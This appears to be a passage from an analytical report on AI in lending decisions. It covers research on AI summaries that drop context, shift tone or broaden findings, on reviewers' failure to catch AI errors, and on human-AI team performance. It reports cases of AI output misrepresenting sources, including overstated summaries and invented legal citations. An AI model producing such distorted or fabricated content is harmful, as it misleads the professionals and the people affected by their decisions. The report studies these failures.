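To find out why decisions changed, Lee and colleagues used a model to split each source into single facts and label them. "Headline" facts carry the main signal, such as a rise in profit. "Context" facts, such as caveats, comparisons and causes, affect how to read a headline. The rest is boilerplate. In the packaging company's statement, the 20% rise in profit is a headline fact and the warehouse sale is context.

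Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the plain summaries. The summaries therefore kept the results but lost much of what a reader needs to interpret them. Summaries of earnings calls lost less context because the calls are shorter, so more of their facts fit into 20 bullet points.

The instructions probably made this worse. The model had to choose the 20 most material facts and put exactly one in each bullet, without combining any. That encourages a model to separate "profit rose 20%" from "including a gain on a warehouse", and the second fact looks unimportant on its own. A bank might lose less context by asking for a few connected paragraphs, though Lee and colleagues did not test this.

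They tested whether missing context caused the flips. For each summary that had flipped a decision, they added some of the omitted facts and had the decision model read it again. Adding context facts restored the original decision in 37% of the flipped filings. Adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts restored it in only 16% to 19%, so the extra length alone can't explain the improvement. For earnings calls, the figures were 33% for context facts and 19% to 27% for the others.

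Missing context is an important cause but not the only one, since most flipped decisions did not return to the original. The choice of summarising model also mattered, with some models tending to push decisions about particular companies towards bearish and others towards bullish. Lee and colleagues found that decisions based on summaries by two different models agreed on about 75% of documents on average. A bank that replaced the model in its document software could therefore start reaching different conclusions about similar borrowers without changing its lending policy.

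### Auditing one summary against another

The simplest remedy was a better prompt. The "preserve context" prompt described the decision the reader would make and instructed the model to keep the comparison needed to interpret a number, such as last year's figure or the company's own forecast, and any caveats that would change the interpretation. This reduced flips from 31.5% to 21.2% for filings. The reduction for calls, from 24.9% to 22.1%, was small enough to be due to chance.

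The most elaborate method adds an audit. GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from another developer, each write a summary with the context-preserving prompt. An AI agent then looks for claims and omissions on which the summaries differ, searches the source for the relevant terms and reads the surrounding passages. It must make at least four such checks. The agent chooses the summary that overstates the source less or, if both overstate it about equally, the one that covers more of the important passages.

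One audited document was an earnings call by the defence company Lockheed Martin. Executives described the opportunity from Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence system, as fluid and impossible to quantify yet. They also warned that they could not rule out further losses on older programmes. One summary presented munitions and Golden Dome as the main new upside and omitted the warning about losses. The other kept both qualifications, and the agent chose it. Gemini, as the decision-maker, reached a neutral decision from the chosen summary, as it had from the full transcript, but a bullish one from the rejected summary.

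Auditing reduced flips to 19.5% for filings and 19.9% for calls. It was significantly better than a plain summary, but its advantage over the context-preserving prompt alone was not statistically significant. For filings, that prompt accounts for about 10 of the 12 percentage points of improvement, so a bank could get most of the benefit by rewriting its instructions. The audit is also cheap, at about three cents per filing compared with just over two cents for a plain summary.

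The auditing agent concentrates on points where the summaries disagree, so it can miss the warehouse sale if both models leave it out. After auditing, about one decision in five still changed, roughly three times the rate from rereading. Lee and colleagues let the agent choose between summaries but not edit them, because in early trials its edits tended to break up the context and make the decisions less faithful.

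Another result suggests that a summary should not always lead to the same decision as its source. Lee and colleagues also tried the method in a commercial product that forecasts share returns for institutional investors. They measured how closely the ranking of companies by predicted return matched the ranking by actual return. Audited summaries improved this measure by 8.3% compared with the full documents and by 23.8% compared with plain summaries, so plain summaries did about 12% worse than the full documents.

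So a good summary can be better than its source, perhaps because it removes text that would distract the forecasting model. A decision flip may be an improvement if the original decision was wrong. Information fidelity is still a useful test when the full document is the best available evidence, as with a loan agreement. But a bank that knows how its past loans turned out can also check whether decisions based on summaries were right.

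### Effects on human readers

There is less evidence about how AI summaries affect people. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured how often AI summaries of product reviews and news interviews changed the tone of the original, then tested whether such changes affect buyers. Averaged over all the models, 26.4% of summaries got a different label from their source when a classifier rated both as positive, neutral or negative.

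UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. Participants chose to buy in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading the original. The gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%, although the university says summaries made people "32% more likely" to buy. Alessa and colleagues report that the price participants would pay also rose by 4.5%.

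The effect is large, but the experiment used only summaries that had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, found this error in only about 4% of review summaries from four models. More of the summaries turned a positive review neutral, so on the whole these models played down praise. The participants also compared a short text with a longer one, so it is hard to separate the effect of tone from the effect of brevity.

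Some of the apparent changes in tone may be measurement errors. In a check, the classifier, GPT-4o mini, agreed with customers' star ratings for 92% of reviews. If it made mistakes at that rate independently on reviews and their summaries, it would label about 15% of pairs differently even if the tone had not changed. The true figure should be lower, because the texts are similar and the mistakes are probably related. But three of the four models in the earlier version appeared to change the tone of 14.5% to 16% of reviews, so it is uncertain how much they really changed it.

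A summary can also change a review's tone without distorting it. One customer praised a tablet's price, apps and speed, complained about its storage and battery, and returned it. The classifier labelled the review neutral but GPT-3.5's summary of it negative. The summary dropped some of the praise but kept the storage problem and the return, which are probably what another buyer most needs to know. It might well have passed a test of decision flips.

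The models are also weak by current standards. They include GPT-3.5 and several small open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The measured frequency of tone changes may therefore be out of date. The measured effect on readers is less likely to be outdated, because it depends on how people respond to a misleading summary rather than on which model wrote it. Professional lenders may respond less strongly than shoppers, but they also have less time per page.

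### Conclusions that become too broad

A subtler change is turning a limited finding into a general one. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) counted three kinds of this broadening in 4,900 AI summaries of scientific abstracts and articles: a result about a specific group became a statement about a whole category, a past-tense result shifted to the present tense, or a description became advice.

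One abstract reported that a weekly dose of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 summarized this as a claim that the drug is an effective and safe option for such patients. The summary left out the dose, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week limit. In a credit memo, "the customer paid on time in 2025" could easily become "the customer pays on time", which suggests a habit rather than one year's record.

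Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries of the same 100 medical articles by experts at *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the AI summaries as for the experts'. If 20% of the experts' summaries contained such conclusions, for example, about 55% of the AI summaries would, making them less than three times as common, not five.

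Results varied greatly by model. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained broad conclusions, as did 65 of the summaries by ChatGPT-4o, 89 by LLaMA 3.3 and 31 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the Claude models' summaries differed significantly from the abstracts. This is only moderately reassuring, because 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries contained broad conclusions, twice as many as the abstracts, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

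Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the overall odds of a broad conclusion, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Lee and colleagues had more success with a prompt that named the comparisons and caveats to keep. The studies used different models and tasks, but they suggest that a bank should specify what its officers need to know rather than just ask for an accurate summary. Peters and Chin-Yee also found fewer broad conclusions when they reduced the randomness with which the software picks each word.

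All ten models are old, since the newest tests date from March 2025. The measure is also strict, because it counts changing "surgery was associated with less cancer" to "surgery is associated with less cancer" as broadening, although few doctors would treat a patient differently because of the tense. Peters and Chin-Yee assessed only whether the claims went beyond the original text, not whether the evidence justified the broader claims. Turning a description into advice is more serious than changing the tense, because the summary then contains a recommendation that the source's authors may have deliberately avoided.

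### How AI summaries compare with human ones

Human summaries also omit and distort, so an AI's error rate means little without a human rate to compare it with. Several studies have favoured AI. Peters and Chin-Yee cite earlier research on clinical texts in which the best adapted models, including GPT-4, produced more complete and correct summaries than people did. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Pu and colleagues in which readers preferred AI summaries, and other work that found AI news summaries about as good as those by professional freelancers.

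Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion with newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three people rated each summary without knowing who or what had written it, and they ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. The material included science news and European Union legal documents, but not loan files.

On a five-point scale, raters scored human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and for faithfulness to the source, but they scored summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 higher for coherence, by 0.13 to 0.25 points. Readers who give only an overall preference can favor a smooth summary without noticing what is missing, which may explain some of the earlier results. In a credit memo, smooth writing could even be a disadvantage if it makes the officer more confident than the content justifies.

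Studies also disagree about invented facts because they define them differently. If a checker compares a summary only with its source, any outside fact counts as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues argue that this penalises human writers, who more often add outside facts to explain the source, while models more often make them up. When they also checked claims against outside sources, the human summaries were more accurate on average. An analyst improves the memo by adding that the packaging company's largest customer has announced a plant closure, even though the loan file doesn't mention it. The officer still needs to know where the information came from.

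The human writers also reorganised and compressed their material more, while the models tended to follow the order of the source. This could matter in lending, because a summary that follows the order of a borrower's documents keeps the borrower's choice of what to put first.

These comparisons may understate how well AI can summarize now, because developers have released stronger models since the tests. They also use carefully chosen human summaries as the standard, while a bank's alternative may be a memo that a junior analyst wrote in an hour, or no summary at all. To find out whether AI would improve its decisions, the bank should compare the AI's summaries with the ones its own staff write under normal deadlines.

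### A trial in asylum cases

The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes an AI tool that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, which can exceed 50 pages. The Home Office tested the tool in two eight-week phases in 2024, with 60 decision-makers using it in the first and 45 in the second. In each phase, 15 others worked without it.

The users reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies that a review took about 49 minutes with the tool and 72 without it. But before the users saw any summaries, technical specialists checked all of them and removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information. The saving does not include the specialists' time, so the benefit to the Home Office as a whole was smaller.

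A review of sampled cases found decisions of similar quality in both groups, and none of the problems it identified concerned the tool. This is encouraging, but decision-makers received only summaries that had passed the specialists' check, so the review can't show how the faulty 9% would have affected their decisions. The pilot was also too small to rule out modest effects on quality. It logged 334 cases in the test group and 95 in the comparison group, and the reviewers examined only a sample of these.

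In a survey of users after the first phase, 77% of respondents thought the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in it. Only 26 people replied, so the 23% is about six people. Some users saved little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot simple.

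The tool became operational on 27 April 2026. Asked in Parliament how the government would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from caseworkers, the minister Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, replied that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. He also cited regular quality checks on interviews and decisions, and said officials were setting out a process for evaluation and feedback. He did not mention a specialist check of each summary before use, which had been the pilot's main protection. The Home Office plans to publish updated results, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*.

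Critics doubt that the requirement to read everything is enough. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing by a British campaign group, objects that the tool writes new text instead of retrieving passages, and can therefore omit facts relevant to a claim. It says the tool uses GPT-4o, the model behind the ChatGPT-4o summaries that often broadened medical findings in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests. The error rate may differ for interview transcripts, which are very different from medical abstracts. But an asylum claim can depend on exactly when something happened and how often, and a summary can easily lose such details.

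The requirement also limits how much time the tool can save. If decision-makers read every transcript in full, the summary mainly helps them find their way around a case or remember it later. The Home Office similarly describes the tool as a way to speed up familiarisation. Decision-makers could save more time if they relied on the summary instead of the transcript, but any omission from the summary would then be much more likely to affect the decision.

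## Do human reviewers catch the AI's errors?

Human reviewers catch some of the AI's errors, but they often miss serious ones, even when they can see the evidence. In one study, doctors who edited AI-drafted messages overlooked about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, and similar experiments with loan officers or auditors are hard to find.

The detection rate is the share of material errors that a reviewer catches, and residual error is what remains after review. An officer's signature on a credit memo shows that the officer approved it, but not what share of material errors the officer would have caught.

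### Why checking is hard

Finding an omission means going back to the source, so thorough checking can cancel out the time the AI saves. Suppose the packaging company's loan file takes three hours to read and the AI's memo takes 20 minutes. Checking the memo's figures against the cited pages might add half an hour, and the officer would still save more than two hours. If the officer also reads the whole file, the job takes longer than it would have without the AI.

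Doctors already face this problem when AI drafts their replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In real-world pilots, clinicians had to edit nearly all the drafts before sending them. The measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt the drafts reduced their burden. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes an analysis of 146,000 patient conversations, warns that doctors may spend more time editing a draft than writing the reply themselves.

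People also tend to defer to an AI more often when its output is harder to verify, according to evidence cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education.

Fluent writing makes the AI's errors harder to catch. Typos or vague passages in a rushed analyst's memo may prompt the reader to look closer, but a language model writes false sentences as smoothly as true ones. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes. But 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, which won't catch a plausible error on an unfamiliar subject. Some respondents said checking would defeat the purpose of using AI, and others had checked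 at first but stopped as they came to trust it.

That growing trust is understandable when errors are rare. If one memo in 50 contains a material error, an officer who reviews five memos a week will encounter an error about once every ten weeks. An officer who catches only a third of these errors will notice one about every 30 weeks, and will probably think the AI is more reliable than it is. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026), an article in *American Banker*, reports that bank leaders have begun to worry that bored staff will miss the mistakes of systems that are usually right.

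These conditions encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it.

### Experiments with wrong AI output

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary-care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulated exercise. Four drafts contained errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

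At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts on average. Even so, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

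Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth edited the draft but left the error in. A bank that counts edits as proof of careful review could be misled, because an officer can improve a memo's wording without noticing that the notice clause is missing.

The doctors had only a short message to check each draft against, whereas a loan officer may have hundreds of pages. On the other hand, the doctors knew that no real patient would receive the reply. The study was small, and it did not measure how many errors the doctors would have made writing the replies themselves.

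Doctors did better in a randomised trial of AI diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

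The doctors who received error-free advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received some wrong advice. The two groups' average scores for diagnostic reasoning were 84.9% and 73.3%, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

These averages understate the harm from each error because the second group received correct advice on half of its cases. If the doctors did as well on those cases as the first group, they must have been right on only about 62% of the cases with errors. That is still much better than the detection rate in Biro and colleagues' study, though some doctors may have avoided the errors by not asking the AI. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

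The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice was worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites another simulated study, of 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

Experience helps reviewers catch the AI's errors, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each came with a rating of how suspicious the image looked, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

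| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had the complete source for each judgement, the images themselves. When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The experiment did not use a language model or a real diagnostic product, and the high error rate was artificial, so these figures don't predict what would happen in a hospital. They do suggest that giving reviewers the source is not enough for them to catch errors once they have seen the AI's answer.

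Virk and Liu (2025) provide the closest evidence from business in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*. They asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in eight AI analyses of a television company's sales data. The participants saw a plain-language explanation of each analysis but not the code. Every task included a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best reviewers would earn $6 on top of their $8 fee.

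Even these warned and motivated reviewers missed serious flaws. The AI was asked about prices between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, and half the participants noticed. None pointed out the variables the AI should have added to its sales data, and most missed that its explanation of sales peaks ignored seasonal effects. Participants flagged explicit mistakes more often than missing elements, which fits the difficulty of finding omissions in summaries. But they had no training in data science, so a credit officer reading a memo about a borrower should have an advantage over them.

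People don't always adopt what an AI gives them, however. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that compared notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could tell the notes apart only barely better than chance, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale. It doesn't show how often they caught its errors, because the researchers compared the notes in general rather than the doctors' responses to known errors.

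### Do reviewers open the sources?

Links to sources make checking easier, but many readers never open them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. They did not mention the references, to see whether the students would use them unprompted. Rates were highest for ChatGPT, where students hovered over about 22% of the references and clicked on about 12%. The students still gave most systems average satisfaction scores above 4 out of 5.

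The study was tiny and used general questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn. A professional responsible for a loan has more reason to click on a source. But *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) also cites earlier studies in which people often failed to check linked sources, and other research in which people engaged more with evidence shown within the interface, for example in a drop-down box. A bank could therefore show the relevant contract clause beside each claim in the memo, so the officer doesn't have to open a separate file.

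Citing sources can increase trust in an AI's answer without making the answer more accurate. Warren and colleagues describe a study by Kim and colleagues in which people were more confident in their answers when the AI provided sources. People who checked the sources became better at judging when to rely on the AI, but they still sometimes relied on it too much.

Invented citations are a good test of professional review because they are relatively easy to catch. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed the court filing without looking up the cases it cited. Several of the cases did not exist, and the airline's lawyers could not find them. In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

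A similar failure occurred at the consulting firm Deloitte. In October 2025 it agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government on a system that penalises welfare recipients. The report cited academic works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A university researcher noticed the problems after publication.

Anyone who searched for these references would have found that they didn't exist. The cases can't show how often professional review fails, because nobody counts the invented citations that reviewers remove or that no one discovers. But a review process that overlooks a nonexistent court case is also unlikely to catch the omission of a notice clause.

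### Does more automation make failures worse?

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation in fields such as aviation and process control. In the four-stage model, the degree of automation rises when a machine takes over more of one stage or moves on to a later one.

Researchers ranked the results within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1. More automation was associated with better routine performance (an average correlation of +0.51), but with worse performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the task themselves (−0.34). People also tended to be less aware of the situation when more was automated (−0.29). Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther.

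The trade-off was steeper in six experiments that compared automation of analysis with automation of decisions. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, though only two of the six appear to have measured the latter. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people stay better prepared when they have to choose the action themselves. A loan officer who has to propose the terms needs to understand the borrower's accounts better than one who only approves the AI's proposal. This is a reason for caution when a bank's AI moves from summarising to recommending, even if each recommendation still needs a signature.

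Some engineers doubt that the effect applies to experts doing complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and that those four offer little support for the trade-off. They later tested the theory with expert operators in a realistic simulator and found no trade-off (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020).

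The original researchers, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulator study had not properly tested their claim. A proper test must include a breakdown, because the theory predicts that higher automation helps as long as the machine works.

Results from control rooms apply only partly to document work. The breakdowns in Onnasch and colleagues' analysis were complete, so people had to take over. An AI that omits a clause keeps producing normal-looking memos, and the officer may never learn that anything went wrong. The correlations are therefore more relevant to a bank that suddenly has to work without its AI than to one whose AI makes a hidden mistake. Loan officers also usually have more time to respond than pilots do. Help with a decision could plausibly weaken a loan officer's grasp of the facts, but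 a bank can't estimate the size of that effect from the correlations.

### Loss of practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that, over time, automation leaves people less prepared to intervene. It takes over most of the work, so they lose regular practice, but they still have to monitor the machine and handle the cases it can't, which are often the hardest. She concluded that operators of automated systems may need more training rather than less.

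She also observed that the first people to supervise an automated system can rely on skills from doing the work manually, but their successors can't. Banks may now be in a similar position. A senior credit officer who has adjusted hundreds of borrowers' earnings by hand may immediately question the packaging company's £250,000 add-back. A junior analyst who has only ever reviewed AI-written memos may not realise that the adjusted figure involved a judgement.

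The junior staff who can benefit most from AI traditionally learn by doing the tasks it now performs. Sisodia (2026) calls this the "AI apprenticeship paradox" in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*. Sisodia also presents evidence from a large study of customer support, in which an AI assistant increased the productivity of novices much more than that of experienced workers, perhaps because it passed on the methods of the best staff.

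But better work with AI doesn't prove that someone has learned to do the work. Sisodia cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in secondary-school mathematics, in which unrestricted access to GPT improved students' results during practice but could reduce their later performance without it. A tutoring version with safeguards for learning avoided much of this harm. Analysts with degrees differ from school students, so the size of any effect in banking is unknown. To measure it, a bank would have to test its analysts without AI from time to time, because the quality of their AI-assisted memos could hide a loss of skill.

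### What helps reviewers

Showing accuracy information alongside AI advice can reduce the harm from wrong advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. They assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

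That gain is about half the 14-point loss in the earlier trial, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different AI models. The traffic lights were based on the average rating from three AI models from different families, so they gave doctors information about which cases to doubt as well as a reminder to be careful. The method would help less with an error that all three models missed, and a doctor who sees a green light might then check even less.

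A confidence rating also needs a clear explanation. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, some read a percentage as the probability that the answer was correct, while others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One assumed high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked its answer. An officer who believed this might skip the check that the rating was meant to encourage.

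Explanations of the AI's reasoning are less dependable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. In the industrial control experiments reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that making automation's activity more visible helped operators when the automation controlled individual components. They did not find the same benefits when it carried out whole procedures, which is closer to how an AI agent works.

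The layout of an AI's analysis may also affect whether reviewers catch its errors. Virk and Liu ran a second survey with 18 people and divided each AI analysis into clear steps. Eight of nine reviewers then noticed that the AI had tested only one price, compared with five of ten in the first survey. When the researchers also listed alternative methods for each step, only four of nine noticed. With so few people, these differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that more information can distract reviewers from a simple flaw.

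Another approach is to make people form their own view first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for the suggestion, or request it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked them less. A bank could have an officer read the key documents and note the main risks before opening the AI's memo. The officer would then have something to compare the memo with, but would lose much of the time saving.

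Training alone does not solve the problem, since the doctors in Pakistan did worse with wrong advice even after a 20-hour course. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. Sisodia proposes a more specific exercise in which students inspect AI output with errors planted in its numbers, citations and interpretation. The proposal has not been validated, but a bank could use the same exercise to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. For example, it could remove the notice clause from a few summaries and count how many officers ask about it, as long as it restores the clause before anyone approves the loan.

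## Do people with AI decide better than either alone?

People usually decide better with AI than without it, but on average a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. Results vary widely between tasks, and studies of real lenders are mixed. Much depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task, and on whether they divide the work or both judge the same case.

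### Two measures of success

Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy is harder to achieve because the person with AI must also do better than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two tasks that show the difference. The same researchers ran both tasks, with the same kind of participants and an equally accurate AI.

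| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Gain over people | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

AI helped people in both tasks, so both show augmentation, but only the bird task shows synergy. With the hotel reviews, people using an AI that was right 73% of the time were right only 69% of the time, so letting the AI decide alone would have been more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it don't.

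The relevant measure depends on the alternatives. If a bank must have a person approve every loan, it can't use the AI alone, so the relevant measure is augmentation, the improvement over the unaided officer. If the bank could automate the step, that improvement isn't a sufficient reason to keep the officer involved.

To combine experiments that score performance in different ways, researchers use an effect size called Hedges' *g*. It divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary:

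*g* ≈ (average score together − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation

*g* also includes a slight correction for small samples. Suppose loan officers judge 100 past loans and get 70 right on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If officers with AI average 76.4 right, *g* is 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average officer with AI would beat about 74% of officers without it. Researchers usually call a *g* of about 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. A negative *g* means the combination did worse.

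### The average result

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI that classify or predict. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23).

The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54), though still much better than people alone. A pilot that compares staff using a strong AI with unaided staff can therefore show a large gain even when the AI alone would have done better.

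The type of task also mattered. When people had to choose among fixed options, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). When people had to create something, such as a text or an image, the combinations did slightly better (*g* = 0.19), but this gain could be due to chance. Approving a loan is a choice among fixed options, while drafting a credit memo is a creation task. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

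In October 2026 the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It draws 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier study. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

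The second figure rests on much less evidence than the first. Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, come from studies that also tested the AI alone. Most studies didn't, so they can't show whether the person helped. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight unusual experiments, the loss shrank from 0.35 to 0.20 but remained statistically significant. The confidence intervals of the two meta-analyses overlap, so the larger loss in 2026 doesn't prove that generative AI makes combinations worse.

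The comparison is also slightly biased against combinations. Researchers use the experiment's own results to determine whether people or AI did better alone, so when the two are almost equal, whichever got lucky becomes the standard. This could account for part of a small loss, but can't easily explain a large one.

An encouraging result from 2024, that people with AI decide better than either alone when people are the stronger party, looks less certain now. In the newer experiments, people with AI beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when people were. A bank should therefore not assume that its best credit officers will decide much better with help from a weaker AI.

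The update also found better results when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. This was true whether the combination was compared with people alone or with the better of people alone and AI alone. The finding fits having an AI extract a borrower's figures while an officer judges whether to accept the add-backs. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned sub-tasks in advance, too few for a clear result.

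The finding about divided work is exploratory and does not show cause and effect. Researchers who divided the work may have picked tasks that are easy to divide, or recruited more capable participants. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many features of the experiments without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes chance findings more likely. In the same set of tests, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, although the 2024 study found no such effect.

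These averages are a rough guide to lending for other reasons too. The outcomes include speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, so a loan officer who reached the same decision faster could count as a gain. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, so the average gain may be too high. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers with little human involvement. In a check of 30 papers, an AI model from another developer found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, but Vaccaro and colleagues want larger, independent checks.

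### How a combination can lose

Suppose an AI gives the right answer on 90 of 100 loan applications, and an officer working alone would be right on 80. The officer sees the AI's answer each time and can overrule it. If the officer overrules 9 of the 90 right answers and corrects 4 of the 10 wrong ones, together they get 85 right, which is five more than the officer would get alone but five fewer than the AI would.

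For yes-or-no decisions, the general formula is

Accuracy together = *a* × (1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*

where *a* is the AI's accuracy, *o* is the share of its right answers that the officer overrules, and *c* is the share of its wrong answers that the officer corrects. The officer improves on the AI only if (1 − *a*) × *c* is greater than *a* × *o*. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, *c* must be more than nine times *o*. If the officer catches a third of the errors, as doctors did with faulty draft messages, even overruling 4% of the right answers would make the pair worse than the AI alone. At 99% accuracy, *c* must be more than 99 times *o*.

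As the AI improves, the officer has fewer wrong answers to correct and more chances to overrule a correct one. An officer who accepts every answer does exactly as well as the AI alone. Automation bias explains why people accept wrong answers, and overconfidence or distrust of software can lead them to reject correct ones.

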